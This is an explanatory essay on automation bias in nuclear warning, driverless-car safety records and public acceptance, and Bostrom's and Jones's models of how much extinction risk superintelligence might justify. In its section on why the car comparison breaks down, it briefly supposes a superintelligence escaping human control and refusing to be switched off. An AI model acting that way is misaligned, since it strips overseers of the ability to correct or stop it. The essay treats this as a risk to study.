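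Identifying aircraft on a screen also differs greatly from Petrov's situation. The cadets had clear features to check and nothing to lose if they were wrong. An officer who sees a nuclear warning may have no quick way to verify it, and must weigh the consequences of ignoring a real attack against those of reporting a false one.

### Whether people or AI would start a nuclear war

One answer to fears about AI and nuclear weapons is that a person is much more likely than a machine to start a nuclear war. The United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. Russia has not, but even the Soviet Dead Hand system left the last step to an officer. As long as humans keep that control, a person has to give the order, and the likely causes of a nuclear war are the old ones, such as a reckless leader, a misread signal or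 a war that gets out of hand. AI might even reduce the risk if it could process warning data faster and more accurately, because leaders would have more time to think and face fewer false alarms.

The argument is right that a person would give the order, but a person can give it because of what a machine reports. If Petrov had trusted his computer, people would have started a war because of a machine's error. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that the next officer in his position may simply believe the system, and a modern AI could make that more likely. Software trained on data is harder to inspect than a system that follows fixed rules, and there is hardly any real data on nuclear attacks for it to learn from. An enemy might also hack it.

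Better technology does not necessarily solve this problem, because people check a machine less carefully when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose an old warning system gives ten false alarms over some period, and officers act on one false alarm in a hundred. The expected number they act on is 0.1. A new system gives only two false alarms over the same period, but officers have learned to trust it and act on one in ten. The expected number doubles to 0.2, even though the new system gives a fifth as many false alarms.

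The numbers are invented, and training might keep officers sceptical enough for the better system to be safer overall. The cadets' results give some reason for hope. But a person who has to judge many targets quickly has less time to question each one. In the 2026 war with Iran, the American military reportedly used an AI system called Maven to get target information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, though commanders still made the decisions.

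Kahn and colleagues regard automation bias mainly as a human failing to be reduced by training, and less as a fault in the software. On that view, the choice between fallible humans and AI is partly a false one. As long as people make the final decision, adding AI to the warning system leaves their existing weaknesses in place and may also lead them to trust the machine too much. Removing people altogether would eliminate that excessive trust, but it would also remove the human judgment that led Stanislav Petrov to report a Soviet missile warning as a false alarm in 1983.

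## Driverless cars and how much safer than people a machine must be

Driverless cars are the best test of the error-rate version of the argument from human fallibility, because people drive trillions of miles a year and police and insurers record many of their crashes. Nuclear decisions are too rare for anyone to compare the error rates of people and machines. Companies have promoted driverless cars for years as safer than human drivers, and researchers can now check that claim against accident records.

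### Does human error cause 94% of crashes?

Supporters of driverless cars often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The figure comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), a fact sheet by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency. Between 2005 and 2007, its investigators studied 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, a sample that represents about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. For each crash they normally recorded one "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events before the impact. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the surroundings, such as an icy road, in another 2%. In the rest, the reason was unknown.

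When the critical reason was the driver, 41% of the errors were failures to notice something, often through distraction, and 33% were bad decisions, such as driving too fast. Poor control of the car accounted for 11%. In another 7%, the driver did nothing, usually because they were asleep.

NHTSA warns that the critical reason is not the cause of a crash and does not mean the driver was to blame. Suppose a driver with worn tyres comes round a badly lit bend, notices a stopped lorry a second too late and skids into it. An investigator might well record a failure to notice, though better tyres, better lighting or a lower speed limit could each have prevented the crash. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) criticises quoting the 94% figure without this warning. One Maine resident cited it to state legislators while arguing that vehicle inspections do nothing for safety. But the investigators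 had mostly just looked at the vehicles from the outside, so they could easily have missed faults that an inspection would find.

An older study of crash causes has had the same problem. According to the website Visual Expert, Shinar, who co-wrote the study, complained that people cited it "for the wrong reason". He said the study had identified cases where different behaviour would have prevented the accident. That is much weaker than saying the behaviour caused the accident, since someone could have prevented almost any crash by doing something differently.

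The 94% also doesn't show how many crashes a machine would prevent. Driverless cars don't drink or fall asleep, but they can make mistakes that people wouldn't, and other drivers can still run into them. If a machine prevented 94 of every 100 crashes but caused 50 that a person would have avoided, the total would fall only to 56. The investigators studied only crashes, so they didn't count the times a driver spotted a hazard and braked in time.

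### How much safer people want the cars to be

People demand more safety from a machine than from a human driver. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) reports a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Half judged the risks of human-driven vehicles and half those of self-driving ones, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Each scenario gave a risk of death, either as one death per so many kilometres driven or as one per so many people. Respondents chose among "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept".

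More people accepted a risk as it got smaller. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers for each kind of vehicle to compare the risks that equal shares of people would accept. Self-driving vehicles had to be about four to five times as safe as human-driven ones (Claims Journal, 2018). According to ASIS International, that means about three to five road deaths per 100,000 people, compared with a worldwide rate of 17.4. The study also produced a stricter standard of about a hundredth of the current traffic risk, which is closer to the safety of trains and airliners.

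Each respondent saw only one version of the survey, so nobody was consciously holding machines to a higher standard. Those asked about machines were less willing to accept the same risk than those asked about people. But the survey used a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers called their results "not conclusive" and said they hoped to repeat the survey in more countries.

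Americans were demanding too. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) analysed answers from 1,745 members of YouGov's panel about how safe an Uber or Lyft ride would have to be before they would take it. Half considered a self-driving car, and half a human driver whose safety the company had measured. On the safety scale, 0% meant as many accidents as the average driver and 100% meant none. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

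Near the top of that scale, small differences in percentage mean large differences in safety. A car that avoids half of all accidents is twice as safe as the average driver, one that avoids 75% is four times as safe, and one that avoids 90% is ten times as safe. At the 75% and 90% levels, respondents were less willing to ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver. At 50%, the gap was small and could have been due to chance.

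This may be partly because people think they are very good drivers. Shariff and colleagues asked respondents what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, which implies that the typical respondent felt about three times as safe as the average driver. People who thought they were safer than a particular driverless car were much less likely to accept a ride in it.

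Some of this confidence could be justified. Suppose that out of every 100 drivers, 90 have one crash per million miles and the other ten, who drink or text at the wheel, have 31. The average is four. A driverless car with two crashes per million miles would be twice as safe as the average driver but twice as dangerous as 90 of the 100 drivers. A careful driver would be sensible to refuse to switch to that car.

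A second survey, of 896 Americans, avoided this problem by asking people to rank themselves among all drivers. A few terrible drivers can make most people safer than average, but only half can be safer than the median driver. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, which means many respondents must have been wrong.

The researchers then tried to correct the overconfidence. They recruited 1,925 people on Mechanical Turk and told half of them that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. This lowered the average self-rating from safer than 73% of drivers to safer than 61%. It also lowered the standard people set for a human driver, but not significantly for a self-driving car. Across the whole experiment, people wanted the self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers on average, and the human driver to be safer than 68%. So overconfidence goes along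 with high demands but may not cause them, since people who come to doubt their own driving can still distrust a machine for other reasons.

### What people do after seeing a machine make a mistake

One such reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's judgement after seeing it err, even when it errs less than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) demonstrated it in five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

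Before the paid round, one group saw the results of 15 of the model's predictions. A second group made 15 predictions and saw their own results, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus. The model was the better choice, though its practice predictions still missed a student's true position by about 23 places out of 100 on average, compared with about 27 for people's predictions.

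People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This also happened in two experiments where people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It happened again when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions instead of their own. Most people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, but even they were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform, although in one experiment that difference could have been due to chance. Seeing the model's mistakes reduced confidence in it every time, while seeing a human's larger mistakes clearly reduced confidence in the human in only one of four experiments.

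Participants were wrong to switch from the model to something worse, but losing some confidence in it was reasonable. The researchers had described it as sophisticated, and participants may have expected much smaller errors.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people followed advice more closely if they believed an algorithm, rather than other people, had produced it. The results above therefore do not show that people distrust algorithms from the start. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the same advice and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. On average, the first group moved 45% of the way towards the advice and the second group 30%. People also gave more weight to an algorithm when predicting the popularity of songs and whether two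 strangers would be attracted to each other. On average, the 119 academics asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected people to prefer the human advice.

Two differences explain most of the apparent conflict. The first is whether people have seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg's participants had not, and Dietvorst's participants who had seen no results also preferred the model or had no clear preference. The second is whose judgement the algorithm would replace. When Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the earlier study, 88% chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

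Driverless cars are at a disadvantage in both respects, because most people hear about their crashes long before riding in one, and drivers compare the machine with themselves. Shariff and colleagues cite an American Automobile Association (AAA) poll in which the share of Americans afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Between those dates, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Roughly 37,000 people died on American roads that year, but no other death received nearly as much attention.

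People also react more strongly when something that is supposed to protect them causes harm. In an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff, which Shariff and colleagues describe, people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. They accepted almost twice the total risk to avoid being harmed by the vaccine. Companies that sell driverless cars mainly on safety may therefore face more anger when one of their cars kills someone.

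People may be more willing to accept driverless cars if they keep some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers even slightly. According to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026), most Americans would still want the option of taking the wheel, which robotaxi passengers don't have.

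### The safety record

The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers appears to be a 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and single-vehicle crashes that caused injuries also fell significantly. An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

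Waymo has an interest in these results, so outside evidence is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. The table includes the IIHS comparison, an analysis of insurance claims described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and Waymo's latest safety claim, reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

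| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer injury crashes |
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| IIHS, July 2026 | about 50 million | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police, 81% fewer injury crashes |
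| Waymo, September 2026 | 271 million | 82% fewer injury crashes |

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to the IIHS figures reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's cars were therefore about three times as safe for crashes overall. For crashes with injuries they were more than five times as safe, which exceeds the standard set by the Tianjin respondents, though those respondents were judging the risk of death.

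The IIHS researchers had to make difficult judgements to get these numbers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that people report only about half of their crashes to the police, while robotaxi companies had to report even minor scrapes. The researchers therefore estimated which robotaxi crashes a human driver would probably have reported, and kept only 22% of the 736 incidents. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Even if every judgement was right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76% because of chance. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Only Waymo voluntarily provided its mileage, so there is no comparable result for its competitors.

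Deaths are harder to compare. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about three in 271 million miles, too few to support a firm conclusion. Injury crashes are good evidence about overall safety, but a machine that is better than people at avoiding ordinary collisions might not be equally good at avoiding fatal ones.

### Has acceptance followed the safety record?

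Public acceptance of driverless cars has risen unsteadily, and much less than their safety record would justify. In AAA's surveys, three-quarters of American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car in both 2016 and 2017, according to Augusta Free Press' *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars*. That share had fallen to 55% by 2022 but jumped to 68% the next year, which surprised AAA's researchers, as Automotive Fleet (2023) reported. In 2025, about 60% were afraid and 13% said they would trust the technology, up from 9% a year earlier, according to AAA.

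The best recent national survey, Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), is also discouraging for the companies. Of the 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026, only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, 16% would be somewhat comfortable, and 71% would be uncomfortable. A newer survey by the research company Cox Automotive found that 55% of Americans were open to using robotaxis, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a person can be open to trying something that makes them uncomfortable. But 18% of Cox's respondents said they had used a robotaxi, compared with 5% of Pew's who had ridden in a driverless car, so Cox may have reached people who were unusually familiar with them.

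People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more positive about them. In Pew's survey, 40% of them were extremely or very comfortable with riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Some of that gap must be because nervous people avoid the cars. But 83% of the riders in Cox's survey said the experience had improved their opinion, which suggests that riding in one changes minds. Riders see the machine perform but don't seem to develop algorithm aversion, probably because most rides end without a crash, whereas participants in the forecasting experiments saw the model miss repeatedly.

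Seeing driverless cars often may improve people's opinion of them, even if they haven't ridden in one. In San Francisco, where robotaxis are common, 42% of voters called self-driving cars a good thing and 18% reacted negatively, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. FOX 7 Austin's *Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards* describes a poll by a group that campaigns for stricter rules, in which 36% of people in Austin considered the cars safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Yet Austin was the only city where the IIHS found no reduction in crashes, so local opinion doesn't seem to follow local accident rates closely. Austin residents do distinguish between companies, though, since they were also the most opposed to Tesla's robotaxis.

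Cox found that 64% of people who had never ridden in a robotaxi would want it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, which Waymo's cars arguably already are. These people may not know or believe Waymo's safety record, but even people who expect machines to drive better than humans can be reluctant to use them. In a YouGov survey of eight countries, reported in Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, people in most of the countries thought driverless cars would one day drive better than humans. Yet only 20% of people in Britain and 31% in the United States would be comfortable riding in one.

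People also worry that driverless cars will hurt employment, a concern that a lower crash rate would not address. More than 60% of British respondents expected the cars to be bad for jobs. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an American study in which about 85% expected job losses. In that study, better-educated and better-informed people were both more willing to ride in driverless cars and more likely to expect economic harm.

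### Why the comparison with superintelligence breaks down

The record of driverless cars supports the error-rate version of the argument as applied to driving. The record might also support that version for other tasks where people can measure results and correct failures, such as reading X-rays. But it is poor evidence that building superintelligence would be safe, because a catastrophe caused by superintelligence would differ from a car crash in several ways.

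A car crash usually harms a few people, and the rest of the fleet keeps going. Cars that run the same software can share a fault, but a company can stop them all while it fixes the problem. The Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reported that Waymo suspended its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites. Government data showed no Waymo incidents linked to freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company seems to have acted before anyone there was hurt. A superintelligence that had escaped human control might not let anyone switch it off, and nobody could recall it after human extinction.

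Researchers also cannot measure the risk of catastrophe as they measure the crash rate of cars, by counting failures. To show with 95% confidence that switching on a superintelligence had less than a 1% chance of causing extinction, developers would need about 300 independent trials without a catastrophe. If the true chance were 1%, humanity would have only about a 5% chance of surviving all 300.

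The comparison also lacks a reliable human baseline. Human drivers have crashed often enough for their risk to be measured reliably, but humanity has never gone extinct, so the background risk in the break-even formula has to be roughly estimated.

These differences also undermine the argument for starting early. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that introducing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Shariff and colleagues explain that early use would save lives sooner and provide data for improving the cars. Starting early makes sense when each failure is small and engineers survive to study it. Weaker AI systems may fail in small ways first, and developers could learn from those failures before building anything capable of killing everyone.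 This would help if a superintelligence failed in the same ways, but its most dangerous failures might be ones that only a much more capable system could produce.

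## The case for accepting a high risk from superintelligence

Many defenders of AI say the danger of extinction is small. Others accept that it may be large but argue that building superintelligence is worth it anyway. Some of them cite the threat of nuclear war, while Nick Bostrom cites ageing and disease, which in his model justify a far higher risk than war could.

### AI as a way out of the nuclear age

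The argument from nuclear war is the purest form of the survival version of the argument from human fallibility. It relies on the premise that a yearly risk of nuclear war adds up to near certainty over enough years. Financial crises and border disputes would not destroy civilisation by themselves, but they can start wars, and wars can turn nuclear. Humanity therefore needs a lasting way to reduce the risk.

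Slow social progress might reduce the risk of war. Wealth now comes more from skills and technology than from land, so conquest is less profitable, and trade ties countries and their elites together. From the late 1980s to the mid-2010s, the risk seemed to be falling. Then power became more concentrated in Russia and China, Russia invaded Ukraine, and North Korea built up its arsenal. People who argue for accepting a high risk from superintelligence conclude that human institutions fail too often to keep a world with nuclear weapons safe.

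That leaves technology, above all superintelligence. A machine that could predict the effects of policies better than any human might propose settlements nobody else would think of, and it would have no nation to favour. Supporters admit that AI might not share human goals, but they reply that human groups don't share one another's goals either, and that some already have nuclear weapons.

The point about repeated risk is right, but the world probably has a lot of time before a nuclear war. At 0.5% a year, the top of Hellman's range for full-scale nuclear war, the world has a 95% chance of avoiding one for the next decade and an even chance of avoiding one for 138 years. War is eventually certain only if the annual risk stays up. If it started at 0.5% and halved every 50 years, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be about 30%. Accepting a high risk from superintelligence may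 be sensible if nuclear war is otherwise imminent, but not if it is probably many decades away.

Other technologies might also help. Supporters of the argument suggest missile shields launched on cheap rockets, artificial food for a nuclear winter, and scattered manufacturing that would leave fewer targets worth bombing. Weaker AI could speed up all of these without the dangers of superintelligence. Supporters challenge anyone who wants to ban advanced AI to propose another solution. Some opponents suggest new voting methods or governments that use prediction markets, and would gladly accept an extra decade of nuclear risk in exchange for more research on alignment. At 0.5% a year, the chance of nuclear war over that decade would be about 5%.

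A more damaging reply is that nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone, as Scouras also argues. If a war killed 80% of humanity, about 1.6 billion people would remain, and some of them could live by farming or hunting. Supporters answer that no open society would survive, and that after perhaps 2,000 years of poverty and military rule people would only face the same decision about AI again. But if so, the two disasters are very different, because humanity would get a second chance after the war but not after extinction.

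The public seems to share this argument's fear more than its hope for AI. In YouGov's polls, nuclear war ranks first among threats to human survival, but few Americans think AI has been good for peace.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas critics of AI sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, but the risk accumulates, and without an operation he will soon die. Surgery might kill him at once or give him many more years in better health. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks everyone alive is in a position similar to the patient's, because everyone will die without a radical advance in medicine.

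In the paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves future generations for later work.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Let L0 be the average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, L1 the life expectancy if a launch goes well, and p the chance that a launch kills everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

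(1 − p) × L1 > L0,

which rearranges to

p < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For L1, he assumes medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. The threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

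Such a high figure depends on curing ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, L1 would be 60 and the threshold would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would rise to 67%.

The risk of nuclear war barely affects the result. A life expectancy of 40 years implies a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Suppose nuclear war accounts for 0.1 of those 2.5 percentage points. A superintelligence that abolished nuclear war but cured nothing would raise life expectancy only to about 41.7 years, giving a threshold of 4%. Curing ageing without reducing the risk of war would give a threshold of 93%.

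The fatal condition in Bostrom's analogy is mainly ageing and death, rather than human folly. His formula would give almost the same answer for a wise and peaceful species with human bodies. He expects a well-behaved superintelligence to help avoid wars and counter new bioweapons, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

### How long to wait

A heart patient might also postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces p by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at 2.5% a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the extra safety is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime. His equations imply a simple rule, which is to launch once p has fallen to

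(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

Here m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (2.5%), m1 is the rate after a successful launch (about 0.07%), and r is the continuous rate at which p falls (5.13% if p falls by 5% a year). Bostrom also considers people who care less about years further in the future. If they discount those years by 3% annually, the denominator increases by 0.03.

The table applies this rule to a superintelligence that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched today.

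| Yearly fall in p | Risk at launch, no discounting | Wait, no discounting | Risk at launch, 3% discounting | Wait, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | none | 37% | 29 years |
| 5% | 32% | 9 years | 23% | 15 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years | 15% | 11 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7 years | 9% | 8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 4 years | 3% | 4 years |

If future years are not discounted, waiting is pointless when safety progress is very slow, and the wait is short when progress is very fast. Discounting favours a later launch because it reduces the value of distant centuries much more than that of the next few years. But Bostrom finds that discounting can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better than life now, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner.

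Risk aversion also favours waiting. Ten extra years probably mean more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom accounts for this with a standard formula. He sets its curvature at 0.26, a typical value in health economics, so the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. In the simplest model, this lowers the threshold only from 97% to 93%.

A curvature of 0.26 seems too low for a decision like this. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, yet someone with that curvature would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death for the same gain. With a curvature of 0.9, the threshold in the simplest model would be 30%.

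The model also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. The model has 2.5% dying every year from the start, because it spreads deaths evenly over time when most people will actually die in old age. This difference can determine whether waiting is better. Suppose, as McAleese guesses, that the risk is 50% and falls by one percentage point with each year of research. If 2.5% of people die during a year's delay, each of them loses an even chance of a very long life, which is as bad as raising the risk by 1.25 points. That outweighs the one-point reduction, so under the model, launching immediately is better. If 0.8% die, the harm is equivalent to only 0.4 points, and waiting is better.

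In his later models, Bostrom drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects a burst of progress once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study it and use it to help with the research. After a year or so, they would have solved the easier problems and progress would slow. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build such a system quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years.

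Tests can work better than a fixed date. In Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. A system with a 95% risk fails almost every test, while one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. The tests therefore identify very dangerous systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

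Medical progress without superintelligence would justify a much longer wait. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, since most of them could expect to still be alive. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. If it is fairly likely, the choice is no longer between superintelligence and death within a few decades.

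### Whose lives and whose decision

Bostrom does not claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. He writes in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he has told critics that the simplest model only gives the level of risk below which launching raises life expectancy. That model leaves out risk aversion and how gains and losses are distributed, so he added more complicated models.

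Critics reply that enormous risks, such as the 32% in the table, can still be worth taking under those models. According to a footnote in the paper, p can mean the expected share of humanity that dies. In the model, a 32% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 32% of people, about 2.6 billion, while everyone else gets a very long life. Most people would regard deliberately killing that many people for the benefit of the rest as an atrocity. Anyone who cares about future generations should consider the gamble even worse, because it might leave no survivors.

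Bostrom answers that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. He adds that some people object to unequal outcomes, not just unequal chances. These are reasonable replies to the comparison with mass killing, but they don't show that a 32% risk of extinction is worth taking.

Many people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom finds that concern for relatives makes little difference overall. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but they might want an earlier one to save her. However, this covers only people who are already alive. Someone can also want humanity to continue, which extinction would prevent and an ordinary death would not.

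Bostrom replies that the person-affecting view may be one part of a fuller moral view, and that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but people who care less about future generations may still care a little, and even a little concern has a large effect on his results. Suppose people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date without discounting moves from 9 years away to about 22, and the risk at launch falls from 32% to 16%.

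The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about this. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Bostrom doesn't appear to have answered this objection.

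Even people who cared only about living longer would disagree about when to launch a superintelligence. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's formula without discounting implies that someone who expects to live another ten years should want to launch immediately, while someone who expects another 60 should want to wait about 15 years, until the risk is 23%. Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch because the old and sick have less to lose and less time to wait. A young person could accept this argument about whose interests should count most and still object to someone else making the decision.

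Häggström also worries that politicians and AI executives may read the paper as advice, even though Bostrom can say that he only worked out what follows from one moral view. It would be paternalistic to launch superintelligence on the grounds that people would want it if they understood their own interests. Häggström suspects that if you asked an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would ridicule the question rather than name a percentage.

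Perhaps few people have ever wanted to live for centuries. Bostrom considers the view that a life is like a cup that is full at about 70, after which extra years add little. On this view, superintelligence should come much later, because an early launch would risk the years that young people can already expect. Bostrom suspects that the view appeals mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but not that they would risk everyone's life to live centuries longer.

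### How much risk economists' models accept

Economists have asked a similar question about wealth. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers when a society should continue with AI that could make it far richer but might wipe it out. In his simplest example, AI has a 1% chance of ending the world each year. The society would choose to use AI for 40 years, according to Markus Academy (2023), a summary of a seminar he gave. By then people would consume 55 times as much as at the start, and the total chance of extinction would be one in three. For comparison, American income per person doubled over the past 40 years, according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Jones's colleagues at Stanford.

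This result assumes log utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. One set of numbers that reproduces it gives life a value of 6 at today's level of consumption and has AI add 0.1 to that value every year, which corresponds to growth of about 10%. After T years, the expected value is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of life:

e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T).

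This rises from 6 at the start to a peak of about 6.7 after 40 years, when the chance of survival is 67%. After that it falls, because each year still carries a 1% risk and people now have more to lose. So in this example, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction yields an improvement of only about 12%.

Jones finds that his models justify much less risk if people gain less from being very rich, which he represents with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 or more. Well-being then has an upper limit, however wealthy people become. With the same starting numbers and a coefficient of 2, unlimited wealth could raise the value of life only from 6 to 7. It would then be best to stop using AI after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

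Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, explains for non-economists that the tolerable risk depends mainly on the size of the growth benefits, the size of the threat, and how consumption affects well-being. Researchers can at least look for evidence of the last in how people respond to ordinary risks. But nobody has chosen between their current life and one with 55 times the income, so any estimate has to extrapolate far beyond the choices people make.

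In a second model, Jones allows for the possibility that AI also improves life expectancy, and Markus Academy notes that the society then becomes much more willing to take the risk. A person who already has plenty to spend may gain little from another million dollars but a great deal from another 50 healthy years. Bostrom likewise finds that most of the case for taking a large risk comes from longer life.

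SIEPR describes the one-in-three result as a risk that people would accept. Jones calculated it by assuming that people's preferences follow a particular formula, without surveying anyone. The fall from 33% to 4% shows how much the result depends on which formula is used.

### What the public would accept

Searches found no representative survey that asks people what chance of extinction they would accept in return for large benefits, though existing surveys ask related questions. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, how much impact extinction would have on society, and whether AI progress should speed up, continue at the same rate, slow down or pause indefinitely. The answers don't show what risk people would accept. Someone who put the risk at 5% and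 wanted AI to slow down might still accept that risk if slowing down proved impossible, or might refuse even 0.1%.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society that deserved far more resources. This is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's choice to count only the people alive now, although someone could want to prevent extinction just to protect themselves and their family. The studies also don't show what people would do if the same technology could either kill them or cure them.

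On the web page *Should we build ASI*, visitors vote on whether to build a superintelligence with a 90% chance of creating a utopia and a 10% chance of killing everyone. In the utopia, people have no diseases, live as long as they want and are all richer than today's richest person. In the imagined vote, the superintelligence gets built only if a majority says yes, which is close to what Häggström asks for. On Bostrom's figures, building it would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 1,260, so anyone who voted no would have to care about something other than the length of their own life. But people who find such a page are probably unusually interested in AI, so their votes could not show what the public wants.

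*Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers of an online forum for the lowest probability of doom that would make it unacceptable to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work). Only 21 people answered its question about what "doom" means, and about 80% of them did not count AI taking power away from humans without killing them. A survey of the public would have to define "doom" first, because someone might accept a 5% chance of losing control but not a 5% chance of death.

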